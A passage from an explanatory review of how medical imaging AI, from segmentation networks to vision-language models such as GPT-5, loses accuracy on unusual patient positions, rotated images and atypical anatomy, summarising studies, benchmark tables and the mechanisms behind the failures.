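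If the 45 supine patients did as well as the lung cancer patients, whose error averaged 6.6 mm with the smaller SMIT model, the 20 prone patients must have averaged roughly 18 mm to bring the whole group's average to 10.0 mm. If the missing dye or the deep breath caused some of the difference, the effect of lying prone was smaller. A few very bad cases may also account for much of the difference. The standard deviation for the whole group was 9.4 mm, almost as large as the average, and the researchers counted each missing structure as a 50 mm error.

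All three models trained at the hospital outlined the right ventricle and the inferior vena cava significantly less accurately in prone patients. The smaller SMIT model also got significantly worse on the other three chambers, the larger one on the left ventricle, and nnU-Net on the aorta. Rangnekar and colleagues conclude that accuracy fell more for the chambers than for the great vessels. That fits the SMIT results better than those of nnU-Net, which got worse on two vessels and only one chamber.

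The nnU-Net model and TotalSegmentator performed acceptably on the breast cancer patients only after someone manually turned the images to the standard alignment. Even then, the nnU-Net model did worse on prone patients than on supine ones, so image orientation cannot fully explain the gap. Lying face down also shifts the heart and changes the shape of the chest wall. The prone and supine groups were made up of different people, so differences in anatomy or treatment may account for some of the gap.

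Rangnekar and colleagues nevertheless describe their model as robust to patient positioning. It was robust in one practical respect, because radiation doses calculated from its outlines closely matched those calculated from manual outlines. That is a lenient test for the breast cancer patients, whose heart chambers received an average of only about 1.3 Gy. When the dose is low throughout the heart, an outline can be a centimetre off and barely change the calculated dose.

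### TotalSegmentator and the upright lung

TotalSegmentator's poor result on the heart is surprising because it did so well on its own test set. Wasserthal, Breit and colleagues (*TotalSegmentator*, 2022) built it at University Hospital Basel to outline 104 structures: 27 organs, 59 bones, 10 muscles and 8 vessels. They used nnU-Net and drew 1,204 CT scans at random from routine work, including trauma cases. On the 65 scans held back for testing, the average Dice score was 0.943.

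That score may be slightly too high. To save time, the team had early versions of the model draw outlines and then corrected them by hand, including those in the test set. A reviewer who starts from a plausible outline may leave small errors uncorrected. The team also excluded 37 scans of arms and legs, and 40 scans in which the annotator could not make out certain structures, for example because disease had badly distorted them. The model was therefore neither trained nor tested on some of the most atypical anatomy in the archive.

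Wasserthal and colleagues list several typical failures. The program can leave out parts of the colon, whose shape and position vary greatly, or of the iliac vessels in the pelvis, which are hard to see without contrast dye. It can give a rib or vertebra its neighbour's number. Doctors usually number these bones by counting down from the top, which neither a person nor a program can do if the scan shows only part of the spine. The program can also outline the heart's chambers inaccurately on scans without dye, which may explain part of the 31.6 mm error in the breast cancer patients, none of whom had dye. TotalSegmentator also produced no outline of either vena cava in most scans. Each missing structure counted as a 50 mm error, so these omissions alone would raise its average considerably.

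The developers also show the program handling bowel that had slipped into a groin hernia, broken bones, a transplanted kidney and a missing spleen. These are individual images without scores, so they show that the program can handle such cases but not how often it does. The team also ran it on whole-body scans of 4,004 patients with multiple injuries. They could have learned a lot about trauma from these scans, but they used the results to study ageing and did not measure accuracy. They discarded any structure whose measured volume was implausibly small.

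Martire, Volz and colleagues (2024), in *Upright to supine image registration and contour propagation for thoracic patients*, tested TotalSegmentator on upright scans, a posture missing from its training data. They were interested in particle therapy, where a clinic can avoid a large rotating beam machine by sitting the patient upright and turning the chair. They compared the program's lung outlines with those drawn by clinical staff, using CT scans of six people with chest tumours, each scanned both upright and supine.

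The average Dice score was 0.96 upright and 0.95 supine, and the average distance between the outlines was 1.3 mm upright and 1.6 mm supine. Four patients scored higher upright and two scored lower, each by 0.01. One upright scan had a Dice score of 1.00 and an average distance of 0.1 mm, which is suspiciously close for outlines drawn separately by a person and a program. Without that patient, the averages would be 0.95 upright and 0.94 supine, so the difference between positions would still be 0.01.

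In three of the six patients, lung volume was 17% to 20% greater upright than lying down. The arms were above the head in the supine scans and down in the upright ones, so the study partly tests arm position, but it can't separate that effect from the change in posture. Sitting up and lowering the arms together did not measurably worsen the lung outlines in these six patients.

The lungs are probably the easiest organs on which to get this result. Air is far darker on CT than the tissue around it, so most of the lung's edge is sharp in any posture, and Martire and colleagues acknowledge that this makes the lungs relatively simple to outline. The same boundary error also lowers the Dice score less for a large organ than for a small one. If a program draws a spherical organ 2 mm too large all round, the Dice score is 0.96 for an organ with a radius of 71 mm (1.5 litres, roughly the volume of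 one lung) and 0.83 for one with a radius of 17 mm (about 20 ml).

The heart would have been a harder test, but the clinic's staff had outlined it as a single structure in all six patients. TotalSegmentator outlines the chambers separately, so the two sets of outlines did not match even in supine scans. The heart study and the upright study therefore do not contradict each other, since the heart study found a loss of accuracy in soft structures whose edges are faint without dye, while the upright study found no loss in organs full of air.

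### Livers with unusual shapes

TotalSegmentator has also been tested on atypical anatomy in patients lying normally. In *Performance analysis of liver segmentation using nn-UNet TotalSegmentator*, Kleiß, Arndt and colleagues (2026) compared 67 healthy livers with 55 scans from eleven groups of diseases and variants. The average Dice score was 0.980 for the healthy livers and 0.933 for the others.

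A few conditions account for most of that gap. Scores were 0.979 for greatly enlarged livers, as high as for healthy ones, but 0.656 for livers full of cysts (polycystic liver disease). The 55 atypical scans fall into eleven groups, or about five scans per group. If five showed polycystic livers, the other 50 would average 0.96, and the cysts alone would explain more than half of the overall loss.

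Cysts change the liver's internal appearance more than its position, so the polycystic result is weak evidence of how position affects accuracy. The beavertail liver is the closest case to an organ in an unexpected place. In this harmless variant, the left lobe is so long that it reaches across to the spleen. Dice scores were significantly lower for beavertail livers, and for shrunken, scarred livers surrounded by fluid, than for healthy livers. Kleiß and colleagues recommend adding beavertail and polycystic livers to the training data.

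Doctors often rated the outlines lower than the Dice scores would suggest, and beavertail livers were among the clearest examples. The extra tongue of tissue is a small share of a large organ, so a program can cut it off and still get a high Dice score, but a surgeon planning to operate there would consider the outline wrong.

### A hand upside down

The largest drop in accuracy comes from a test in which the patient's body did not change. Doctors estimate a child's bone age from a hand X-ray and compare it with the child's real age to detect delayed or early development. A model from the company 16Bit won the 2017 bone age competition run by the Radiological Society of North America (RSNA). On 1,202 hand X-rays from outside the competition, its average error was 6.9 months, and 194 of its answers (16%) would have changed the child's diagnosis, according to *Generalizability and Bias in a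 Deep Learning Pediatric Bone Age Prediction Model*.

A group at the University of Maryland then rotated and flipped the images, changed their brightness, contrast and resolution, swapped black and white, and added a side marker, according to AuntMinnie's *New study questions reliability of bone age AI* (2022). Every kind of change except the side marker significantly increased the error. Turning the hands by 180° raised the average error from 6.9 to 45.2 months. The model mostly erred toward younger ages, with the average prediction falling from 135 to 98 months, or about three years.

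AuntMinnie reports that rotation caused 30% more errors that would change a diagnosis. Their share rose from 16% to about 46% if that means percentage points, but only to about 21% if it means a relative increase, which would be surprisingly low for an average error of nearly four years.

The group published the full study, *Evaluating the Robustness of a Deep Learning Bone Age Algorithm*, in *Radiology: Artificial Intelligence* in 2024. Santomartino, Putman and colleagues (2025) confirm that the errors appeared in two public image collections in their summary for RSNA's catalogue of models, *16Bit Deep Learning Bone Age Model (RSNA Pediatric Bone Age Challenge winner)*. They caution that other designs may behave differently and that the version they tested is no longer publicly available.

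Whether the test was fair depends on how often hospitals produce such images, which a 16Bit representative asked about at the 2022 presentation. Santomartino conceded that some of the changes were extreme but said that rotated images are not uncommon and that milder changes also raised the error. The journal article, as quoted in Health Imaging's *Even AI struggles to work under stress, study suggests*, argues that clinical practice has no standard of orientation. Neither answer establishes how many hand films reach such a model upside down, and a technician who noticed one could correct it with one click.

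*Iterations on a Classic* (2024) describes a bone-age model whose training images included rotated and flipped hands. Its average error on similarly altered test images was 5.6 months, so the weakness is not inherent to the task.

### Comparing the losses

| What was unfamiliar | Study | Cases | Familiar | Unfamiliar |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Image orientation: hand turned 180° | Santomartino and colleagues | 1,202 images | 6.9 months' error | 45.2 months' error |
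| Patient position: chest turned 12° to 20° | Fok and colleagues | 20 simulated patients | Dice 0.84 | Dice 0.79 and 0.77 |
| Patient position: prone, heart | Rangnekar and colleagues | 45 supine, 20 prone | No separate average | Worse on 3 to 5 of 8 structures |
| Patient position: upright, lungs | Martire and colleagues | 6 patients | Dice 0.95 | Dice 0.96 |
| Atypical anatomy: liver | Kleiß and colleagues | 67 healthy, 55 atypical | Dice 0.98 | Dice 0.93 (polycystic 0.66) |

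The hand test has by far the largest effect and the largest sample. It also made the most extreme change, turning images 180°, the furthest they can be from upright, while Fok and colleagues stopped at 20°. Differences in months of bone age also can't be compared directly with differences in Dice score. The ranking could easily change if someone tested one model on one task with all three kinds of unfamiliar position, which none of these teams did.

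There is much less evidence on posture than on image orientation. It comes from three studies with a total of 46 people in unfamiliar positions, 20 of whom were turned only digitally, and none of the studies set out to include injured patients. In this small group, accuracy did not fall for air-filled lungs, fell slightly for collarbones, and fell for the heart chambers by an amount that can't be determined from the published averages.

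At least for moderate turns, position seems to be a smaller problem than a change in the source of the images. Turning the patient by up to 20° lowered the Dice score of Fok and colleagues' network by 0.05 to 0.07, while moving from real to synthetic films lowered it by 0.09 with the patient facing straight ahead. The Adelaide hip-fracture model's drop in sensitivity at a new hospital also supports this.

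## Why does a network fail on an organ it has seen thousands of times?

Turning a hand X-ray upside down doesn't change the bones, but it greatly increased the 16Bit bone-age model's error. Several features of how networks process images and learn can cause errors like this. Different ones apply to different kinds of unfamiliar position, and some can make a network fail even on a normal organ in its usual place.

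### Filters that depend on direction

Many imaging models are convolutional networks, which slide a small grid of numbers, called a filter, across the image. At each position, the network multiplies each number in the filter by the brightness of the pixel beneath it and adds up the products. The sums form a new image, which the next layer processes with its own filters. According to Lu and colleagues, whose liver program did poorly on a patient lying on one side, the design's major advantage is that it uses the same filter at every pixel, which saves memory and improves performance.

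Using one filter everywhere also makes the layer equivariant to shifts. A function f is equivariant to a change T if, for every image x,

f(Tx) = T f(x)

Shifting an image and then applying a convolutional layer gives the same result as applying the layer and then shifting its output. If the liver moves ten pixels to the right, the layer's response to it also moves ten pixels to the right. This is because the output at position p is the sum of w(k) · x(p + k), where k runs over the places in the filter and w(k) is the number at each place. Shifting the image by s turns x(p + k) into x(p + k − s), so the new output at p is the old output at p − s.

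The same argument doesn't hold for rotation unless the filter looks the same after turning. For example, suppose a 3×3 filter in which every row is (−1, 0, 1) is applied to a patch in which every row is (0, 0, 1), a dark area with a bright strip on the right. Each row contributes 1, so the response is 3. If the patch is turned by 90 degrees so that the bright strip runs along the top, the top row contributes −1 + 0 + 1 = 0 and the other rows also contribute 0, so the response is 0. After a turn of 180 degrees, the response is −3, which many networks, including the one by Lu and colleagues, replace with zero before the next layer.

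A convolutional network without built-in rotation can compensate by learning more filters. *Transversal Pooling Neural Networks* (2026) points out that such a network, trained on rotated images, would need edge filters at many orientations, while a network with rotation built in would need only one. Ordinary scans probably teach a network most of those edge filters, because the outline of a liver runs in many directions. The bigger difficulty is likely in the later layers, which combine edges into shapes. A filter there might respond to a dome above a straight border, but ordinary training scans don't teach the network to recognize the same arrangement upside down.

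This mechanism can explain errors on images stored in the wrong orientation, like the upside-down hands. It can also explain errors on a patient who has rolled over, because the organs in each CT slice then appear rotated. It doesn't explain errors on a patient who lies a few centimetres off centre.

A turn in depth, like a patient twisting in front of an X-ray detector, seems to be even harder for networks than a turn within the image. In *Progress and limitations of deep networks to recognize objects in unusual poses*, Abbas and Deny (2022) tested 38 networks on both kinds of turn, using computer models of 17 everyday objects, such as a tractor and a park bench. Accuracy on unusual poses was 14.5% lower than on upright objects for the best network and 45.5% lower for the worst. Most networks did slightly worse on turns in depth.

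Abbas and Deny also found that unfamiliar changes compound. When they both turned and resized an object, most networks' accuracy was close to the product of their accuracies for each change alone. A network that is right on 80% of turned objects and 70% of resized ones would be right on about 56% of objects with both changes. A trauma patient who lies crookedly with an arm in the frame might cause the same problem, although the study used no medical images.

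### How a network picks up absolute position

A network's layers are not perfectly equivariant to shifts, so it can distinguish the left of an image from the right by more than the tissue there. One other clue comes from the image border. A filter centred on a border pixel extends past the image, and software often fills the gap with zeros. If the filter from the example passes over a blank image in which every pixel is 1, its response is 0 everywhere inside, but 3 along the left border and −3 along the right (2 and −2 in the corners). These responses mark the sides of even a blank image, and each further layer of 3×3 filters can carry the marks one pixel inwards. The arithmetic shows that this information is available, but a given medical network may make little use of it.

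The final layers of a network can also tie a pattern to a location in the image. Perin and Deny (2024), in *On the Ability of Deep Networks to Learn Symmetries from Data*, compare two designs. In one, the network averages each filter's responses over the whole image before classifying it, which discards their location. In the other, each location has its own weight, so the same pattern can count towards "liver" on one side of the image and against it on the other. The averaging design always gives the same answer when the image shifts, provided the software joins opposite edges so that the image has no border, but its answer can still change when the image rotates.

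Transformers, the other common design, cut the image into patches and calculate how strongly each patch should draw on every other. *How Do Transformers Learn to Represent Symmetries?* (Santos-Escriche, Lin and colleagues, 2026) points out that the basic calculation ignores the order of its inputs. Shuffling the patches would only shuffle the outputs. Because the arrangement of an image matters, developers usually attach a code to each patch that gives its place in the grid.

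Position codes give a transformer the absolute location of each part of an image. The liver appears on the left of a standard CT slice, so the transformer can learn to associate the codes for that area with the liver. In a patient with mirrored organs, the same codes accompany the spleen and stomach.

### Neighbouring organs as evidence

A patch of liver is hard to identify on its own. Lu and colleagues note that the liver is about as bright on CT as the heart, the right kidney and the spleen, so a network has to use the surroundings too. Judging by the filter sizes they list, each voxel's label in their network depends on a region about 130 voxels wide, roughly half the width of the 249-voxel input.

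A change in the surroundings can therefore alter the label a network gives a normal organ. *Handling Geometric Domain Shifts in Semantic Segmentation* (Seidlitz, Sellner and colleagues, 2024) tested this on photographs of open surgery in pigs. The models labelled 19 classes, mostly organs and other tissues. Some processed the whole photograph at once, some used small patches, and some classified each pixel from its colour alone. The researchers then tested the models on organs without their usual neighbours. Surgical cloth covered everything except one organ, software blanked out part of the image, or gloved hands lay over the abdomen.

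On ordinary colour photographs, the whole-image model had an average Dice score of 0.83. In unfamiliar scenes, its score fell by 10% to 46%, depending on the scene. A 46% loss would bring it to about 0.45. The single-pixel models were the least accurate on ordinary scenes, but their scores did not fall when neighbouring organs were missing. This is good evidence that the whole-image model's losses came from missing context, because the visible tissue was the same for both.

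The pattern of errors also fits this explanation. In a version of the whole-image model that used 100 colour bands, the largest loss was in labelling the gallbladder after the liver was removed. The liver normally makes up 84% of the gallbladder's border. The losses in the removal test are probably somewhat exaggerated, because for each organ the researchers reported the removal that caused the largest loss.

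Context also affects networks trained on everyday photographs. When Abbas and Deny rotated only the background behind an upright object, the weaker networks became less accurate. The best networks instead had trouble with rotated objects on upright backgrounds. They were more accurate when the background turned with the object, perhaps because a mismatch between the two interfered with recognition.

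The gloved hands in the pig study are the closest comparison to an arm lying across a trauma patient's abdomen. But a hand hides organs from a camera, while CT still shows what lies under an arm. The arm instead changes the organs' surroundings on CT, putting bone and muscle in front of the abdominal wall, where routine scans show air. It is reasonable to expect this to affect how a network labels nearby organs, but that is an inference from photographs of pigs. The same mechanism could cause errors near atypical anatomy, for example if a displaced stomach leaves a normal spleen without its usual neighbour.

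### When the usual layout outweighs the image

Sometimes a network labels an organ that isn't there. Luo, Li and colleagues (2024), in *Rethinking Abdominal Organ Segmentation (RAOS) in the clinical scenario*, trained seven networks on CT scans of 220 patients who had not had an organ removed. They tested the networks on 74 patients who had had an entire organ removed. The networks labelled the missing organ in 60% to 94% of cases, depending on the network, averaged over eight kinds of organ. All seven labelled a left adrenal gland in every patient who no longer had one. Some of these figures seem to come from very few patients. The results for the left kidney are all either 67% or 100%, which is consistent with only three patients missing that kidney.

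Such errors suggest that the networks have a strong anatomical prior, though the organs around the gap could also have led to the label. Luo and colleagues suggest that surgery disrupts the normal anatomy or its appearance, but they did not test whether this caused the errors. Their patients had missing organs, not displaced ones, so the study doesn't show how the networks would handle a liver on the wrong side.

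Having a prior is not a mistake in itself. Bayes' rule gives the right way to combine it with an image:

odds of mirroring after the image = odds before × likelihood ratio

The likelihood ratio is how many times more probable the image is if the organs are mirrored than if they are not. Suppose, for illustration, that 1 person in 10,000 has mirrored organs, so the odds beforehand are 1 to 9,999. If a blurred or partial image is 1,000 times likelier under mirroring, the odds rise to about 1 to 10, a probability of only 9%, so a reader who assumes the usual layout is right 91% of the time. If a clear image is 1,000,000 times likelier under mirroring, the odds rise to about 100 to 1, a probability of 99%. A reader who still assumes the usual layout then makes an error by giving too little weight to clear evidence.

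A network could underweight the evidence by judging each organ separately. Suppose the liver, the stomach and the heart each provide a clue that is 100 times more likely if the anatomy is mirrored than if it is normal, and that the clues are independent given the layout. One clue raises the probability of mirroring from about 0.01% to only 1%, but all three together are 1,000,000 times more likely under mirroring and raise it to 99%. A network that labels each voxel from a limited region may never combine the clues, and could reject the correct layout at each organ. This explanation is possible, but Luo and colleagues' results can't confirm it.

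The network also has to learn what a mirrored body looks like, and it may have no examples. TotalSegmentator's developers drew 1,204 scans. If 1 in 10,000 bodies is mirrored, a random collection of that size has about an 11% chance of including at least one.

Bayes' rule also applies to distinguishing situs inversus, in which a patient's organs are mirrored, from an image file saved backwards. Without a side marker, the image fits both explanations about equally well (a likelihood ratio of about 1), so the odds depend on how common each one is. If hospitals mirrored 1 file in 1,000 by mistake and 1 patient in 10,000 had situs inversus, a mirrored image would be about ten times as likely to come from a mistake as from the patient's anatomy.

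A program can also use its prior only where the image doesn't show the structure. *An Anatomy-guided 3D Segmentation Pipeline for Prostate Surgical Phantoms from CT Scans* (2026) describes software that outlines the parts of an artificial prostate without a trained network. It uses the image where a structure is visible and a standard outline, or atlas, where the wall is not visible. The atlas still extends too far at the two ends of the prostate, where no wall limits it.

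### Position as a shortcut

A model can also fail because position helped predict the answer in its training data. Researchers call a clue a shortcut if it predicts the answer in the training data but isn't part of the disease. Badgeley, Zech and colleagues (2019), in *Deep learning predicts hip fracture using confounding patient and healthcare variables*, looked for shortcuts in 23,602 hip X-rays, 3% of which showed a fracture. They shrank each image to 299 by 299 pixels, used a network pretrained on everyday pictures to turn it into 2,048 numbers, and trained simple classifiers on those numbers.

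The classifiers also identified the scanner model with an AUC of 1.00 and the scanner's manufacturer with an AUC of 0.98. They predicted whether a doctor had marked the order as a priority (0.79) about as well as they predicted a fracture (0.78). Without any image, the hospital variables predicted fractures with an AUC of 0.89. A model that recognises the scanner can therefore predict fractures well if, for example, the emergency department has its own machine.

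To find out how much the fracture classifier relied on such clues, Badgeley and colleagues built test sets in which the clues didn't help. They matched patients with unbroken hips to those with broken hips on more and more variables.

| How the broken and unbroken hips were matched | AUC for fracture |
|---|---|
| Not matched | 0.77 |
| Age and sex | 0.76 |
| All patient variables, including pain and recent falls | 0.67 |
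| Patient and hospital variables | 0.52 |

When everything was matched, the classifier did no better than guessing. It had apparently learned which patients tend to have fractures and very little about fractures themselves.

A model need not rely so heavily on shortcuts. When the researchers repeated the test on the Adelaide hip-fracture model, reported earlier by Gale and colleagues, its AUC stayed at 0.99 after matching, though they had fewer variables to match. One plausible reason is that the Adelaide model was much better at finding fractures to begin with. Shrinking an X-ray to 299 pixels across may erase a fine crack but preserve the overall look that the scanner gives the image.

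Badgeley and colleagues did not study posture, so its role as a shortcut is an inference. It could serve as one because it is easy to see in the image and depends on how badly hurt the patient is. A related feature, the side of the body, was prominent in their data. When they grouped the X-rays by the network's 2,048 numbers, the images separated by scanner and then, within each scanner, into left and right hips.

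Suppose a training set contains 1,000 trauma CTs. The arms are down in 200 of them, and 80 of those patients have a torn spleen. The arms are raised in the other 800, and 40 of those patients have a torn spleen. A model that ignores the spleen and flags every scan with the arms down would have a sensitivity of 67% and a specificity of 86%. It would flag every trauma patient at a hospital that scans them all with their arms down.

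This kind of shortcut causes different errors than missing context does. The model raises false alarms on uninjured patients with lowered arms and misses injuries in patients with raised arms. Both postures were common in training, but how often each one accompanies an injury has changed. A similar shortcut may explain why shoulder position could cause errors in the Covid-19 model.

### Learning a symmetry from examples

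None of this would matter much if a network could infer that a rotated organ is still the same organ. Mathematicians call a change that preserves an object's identity a symmetry. Perin and Deny asked whether a network trained on some objects in every pose will recognise another object in a pose not shown for that object during training.

Researchers tested this with handwritten digits, each turned to eight angles 45 degrees apart. In training, nine digits appeared at every angle, while the tenth, say the 5, appeared at every angle except upright. The researchers trained a convolutional network, a transformer and a simpler network, and repeated the experiment with each digit in turn as the exception. All three did well on new examples of the poses they had trained on, and considerably worse on the withheld pose. Training for more than 1,000 passes through the data did not help. The networks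 improved when the researchers added more angles until the gap on either side of the missing pose was small enough.

Perin and Deny explain this failure with a theory of extremely wide networks. Training such a network amounts to kernel regression, which predicts a new image's label from its similarity to the training images. The network's design determines the similarity measure.

In a small example, a model is trained to distinguish two shapes, A (labeled +1) and B (labeled −1), using normal and mirrored images of B but only a normal image of A. Suppose each image has a similarity of 1 to itself, 0.2 to its own mirror image and 0.5 to either image of the other shape. Kernel regression then predicts −1.51 for the mirrored A and misclassifies it as B. If the 0.2 and 0.5 are swapped, so that an image resembles its own mirror image more than the other shape, the prediction is 0.33 and the mirrored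 A is classified correctly.

For images that alternate between the two classes in a regular ring, Perin and Deny derive the error directly:

error = λ_N⁻¹ / ⟨λ⁻¹⟩

The λs are the eigenvalues of the table of similarities, which measure the strength of each repeating pattern in it. λ_N belongs to the pattern that alternates between the classes, and the angle brackets mean the average. The eigenvalues in the failed example are 2.2, 0.8, 0.8 and 0.2, and λ_N is the last of these, so the error is 5 / 1.99 = 2.51, the distance from −1.51 to the correct answer of +1. An error below 1 still gives the right class. Moving the classes further apart lowers the error by raising λ_N. Adding poses between the existing ones lowers it by making some of the other eigenvalues very small, which raises the average in the denominator.

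In this theory, success depends on local similarity, and nothing in the calculation transfers what was learned about rotating one object to another. Perin and Deny note that an upside-down 4 may look more like a 6 than like an upright 4 when compared pixel by pixel.

The theory predicts that training on thousands of livers in one pose does little to help a network recognize a liver in another. Those scans teach the network how livers vary between people, but they show almost no poses between the usual one and the unfamiliar one. Seeing arms in many positions in the same scans wouldn't help much either. A small rotation should cause few errors because the organ still resembles the training examples, and a larger one should cause more. This is consistent with the collarbone network, which stayed accurate up to about 10° and lost some accuracy beyond that, but many other explanations would predict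 the same result. Mirrored organs should be especially hard to recognize because no series of intermediate poses connects the usual layout to its mirror image.

The theory applies imperfectly to real networks, which are not infinitely wide and can change how they measure similarity as they learn. Perin and Deny accept that larger datasets or other ways of training might let a network learn a symmetry. In their own experiments, the convolutional network that averages its responses over the whole image did better than the theory would suggest. It made remarkably small errors on withheld rotations, possibly because small details look alike in every pose. Their experiments also involved classifying digits rather than outlining organs.

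Santos-Escriche and colleagues obtained a more encouraging result with small transformers. They trained the models on three-dimensional shapes of household objects, each given as a list of points and shifted, turned or resized by limited amounts. The transformers learned to tolerate larger changes than any in training. For rotation, the researchers traced this to how a transformer compares points. The comparison can depend on the inner product of two points, which combines their distances from the centre with the angle between them and stays the same when the whole object turns.

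The two findings are compatible because the tasks differed in ways that favoured the point-cloud transformers. Their training showed every class of object in altered positions, while Perin and Deny withheld a pose from one class. They also received coordinates without position codes. A transformer that reads CT patches has those codes, and the contents of each patch change when the patient turns. Even the point-cloud transformers had more difficulty learning shifts and rotations together than either alone, and a patient who rolls over on the scanner table usually shifts as well as rotates.

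## Do larger, general-purpose models read unusual anatomy correctly?

Most of the networks described so far learned a single task from scans alone. Vision-language models, such as GPT-5, are much broader, and their developers train them on material from across the internet. In these models, a vision encoder turns an image into lists of numbers. A language model then combines these numbers with the user's question and writes an answer.

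This breadth might help with unusual anatomy. Even if the training data contained few or no scans of people with mirrored organs, the training text almost certainly described the condition. A model that could connect that description to a scan would recognise the arrangement.

### Mirrored hearts, fused kidneys and extra fingers

*6 Fingers, 1 Kidney* (Mayer, Kalinowski and colleagues, 2025) tested 25 vision-language models on its AdversarialAnatomyBench collection, which has 100 images of atypical anatomy and 100 matched images of typical anatomy. The images include X-rays, CT and MRI slices, ultrasound scans and photographs. The 34 questions require no diagnosis. They ask, for example, how many fingers a hand has, and the correct answer for an atypical image is never the one that would be right for most people.

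The question most relevant to position is which side of the body the apex of the heart (its lower tip) is on. Most of the models answered "left" for a patient with situs inversus, whose heart points to the right. But only four of the 100 atypical images come with this question, so even a model that got all four wrong could have a true accuracy as high as 60% on such images.

The answer "left" may also be better than it looks. Mayer and colleagues removed markings that would have given an answer away. If these included the "R" or "L" on a chest X-ray, a model could reasonably have mistaken mirrored organs for a flipped image.

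In another seven pairs of images, the model has to judge whether the liver touches the spleen, as it does in people with a beavertail liver. But most of the benchmark covers organs that are unusual in number or form rather than position. In 61 of the 100 pairs, the model has to count something, such as fingers, kidneys or teeth.

Across all the questions, the 25 models averaged 71% on typical images and 28% on atypical ones. Three medical students with little radiology experience, in their third, fourth and sixth years, answered the same questions.

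| | Typical | Atypical | Difference in percentage points | Relative drop | Bias rate |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| Medical students | 91.2% | 83.0% | 8.2 | 9% | 11.7% |
| GPT-5 | 79.9% | 43.9% | 36.0 | 45% | 49.1% |
| Llama 4 Maverick | 67.1% | 40.8% | 26.3 | 39% | 48.2% |
| Gemini 2.5 Pro | 81.0% | 40.0% | 41.0 | 51% | 50.0% |
| Gemini 2.5 Flash | 89.9% | 25.0% | 64.9 | 72% | 71.0% |
| Lingshu-7B (medical) | 42.9% | 11.1% | 31.8 | 74% | 36.0% |

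The two middle columns show the same drop in accuracy, one in percentage points and the other as a percentage of the model's score on typical images. GPT-5's accuracy fell by 36 percentage points, a relative drop of 45%. The paper's abstract gives the relative drops for the three best models (39% to 51%), which are easy to mistake for percentage points.

On images of atypical anatomy, the 25 models answered correctly 28% of the time on average. In another 59% of answers, they gave what would have been correct for typical anatomy, such as "five" for a hand with six fingers. This share is called the bias rate. The remaining 13% were wrong in some other way. For patients whose kidneys had fused into one, the models counted two kidneys in 96% of cases.

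A model can have a low bias rate and still read atypical images poorly. Lingshu-7B, a medical model, had the lowest bias rate of the 25 models but also the lowest accuracy on atypical images, because more than half of its answers were wrong in some other way.

Gemini 2.5 Flash's results show how ordinary benchmarks can mislead. It was the most accurate of the 25 models on typical images, within two points of the students, but on atypical images it gave the standard answer 71% of the time. A program that ignored every image and always gave the standard answer would score close to 100% on the typical half of the benchmark and 0% on the atypical half, so a high score on typical images alone is weak evidence that a model reads images well.

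Accuracy also varied widely between conditions. GPT-5 got every atypical image wrong for 16 of the 34 questions. If each question counts equally, regardless of how many images it has, the gap between GPT-5's two scores widens from 36 to 46 points. Many questions have only a few images, so the scores for individual conditions are very uncertain, but bad luck alone is unlikely to explain zeros on almost half of the questions.

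Mayer and colleagues checked whether the atypical images were just lower in quality. Standard measures of image quality were similar for both halves, and the gap remained when they blurred all the images, lowered their contrast and added noise. All the images came from public sources, so some may have been in the models' training data. That would tend to raise the scores, so it can't explain why they are so low.

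### Bigger models, warnings and more reasoning

Mayer and colleagues tested whether size helps by comparing five of Alibaba's Qwen3-VL models, which range from 2 billion to 235 billion parameters (the numbers adjusted during training). Accuracy rose from 71.0% to 78.0% on typical images, but only from 25.0% to 25.9% on atypical ones. The researchers conclude that scale alone does not solve the problem.

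Their own results for other families are less clear-cut.

| Family | Accuracy on atypical images, from the smallest model to the largest |
|---|---|
| Qwen3-VL | 25.0%, 23.0%, 27.1%, 22.0%, 25.9% |
| Gemma 3 | 37.0%, 24.0% |
| Claude 4.5 | 26.0%, 26.0% |
| Llama 4 | 28.9%, 40.8% |
| GPT-5 | 27.1%, 31.9%, 43.9% |
| Gemini 2.5 | 18.0%, 25.0%, 40.0% |

In the last three families, the largest model beat the smallest by 12 to 22 points. OpenAI, Google and Anthropic do not publish the sizes of GPT-5, Gemini and Claude, so the order in those rows follows how the companies market them. The larger versions may also differ in training, so the table doesn't show that size itself helps. The claim that "size makes no difference" holds for Qwen3-VL and Claude, but not for the benchmark as a whole. Even the best of these models got more than half of the atypical images wrong.

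Warning the models that an image might contain rare cases or non-standard anatomy had a modest effect. Of the eight models given this warning, seven improved by 4 to 14 percentage points and GLM-4.5V got 6 points worse. Telling a model to act as a medical expert and ignore population biases did not help. The researchers tried nine more prompts on GPT-5, Gemini 2.5 Pro and Llama 4 Maverick, including one that told the model to describe the image before answering and another that told it to reason in German, in case the bias was tied to English. None of these prompts closed the gap, and neither did showing the three models two solved examples first, one typical and one atypical.

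More reasoning made little difference on atypical images. If the vision encoder fails to pick up a sixth finger, reasoning can't recover it. Some models can write out intermediate steps before they answer, and the user can set how long this reasoning may be. From the lowest setting to the highest, GPT-5's accuracy on typical images rose by about 6 points, but on atypical images it stayed between 42.9% and 43.9%. The accuracy of Gemini 2.5 Pro and Claude 4.5 Sonnet on atypical images also changed by no more than 4 points.

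The models rarely answered "Unsure" when the researchers allowed it, doing so for an average of 3.1% of typical images and 2.5% of atypical ones. Gemini 2.5 Pro and Llama 4 Maverick never did. If the models had detected something odd about the atypical images, one would expect more "Unsure" answers for those than for the typical ones.

Asking directly whether an image showed anything atypical didn't work any better, because most models flagged most images, including typical ones. Gemini 2.5 Pro flagged 99 of the 100 atypical images but identified the relevant variant in only about a third of them. Some of the typical images may contain unrelated abnormalities, so some of the flags on those images may have been correct.

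A similar pattern appeared when Mayer and colleagues turned 70 of the images into treatment decisions. In one, the model sees an ultrasound scan of a pregnancy and has to decide whether the hospital should call a second neonatal resuscitation team for the delivery. The correct answer is yes if the scan shows twins or triplets.

| | Right decision, atypical anatomy | Right decision, typical anatomy |
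|---|---|---|
| GPT-5 | 88.6% | 22.9% |
| Gemini 2.5 Pro | 80.0% | 42.9% |
| Llama 4 Maverick | 77.1% | 20.0% |

The models now seem to do better on atypical anatomy, but they were mostly choosing the more cautious option, which is correct for atypical anatomy and wrong for typical anatomy. GPT-5's two scores average 56%, while always choosing the cautious option would average 50%. The researchers treat these results as preliminary because they depend heavily on the wording of the questions. Still, they are a reason not to test a model only on patients with unusual anatomy.

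### How a sentence in the prompt changes the answer

In one experiment, Mayer and colleagues tried to reverse three models' bias toward typical anatomy. They told the models that the image probably showed atypical anatomy, stated what the answer would then be, and instructed them to answer differently only if the image showed direct evidence for another answer. The suggested answer was correct for atypical images and wrong for typical ones.

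| | Atypical images, normal prompt | Atypical images, correct suggestion | Typical images, normal prompt | Typical images, wrong suggestion |
|---|---|---|---|---|
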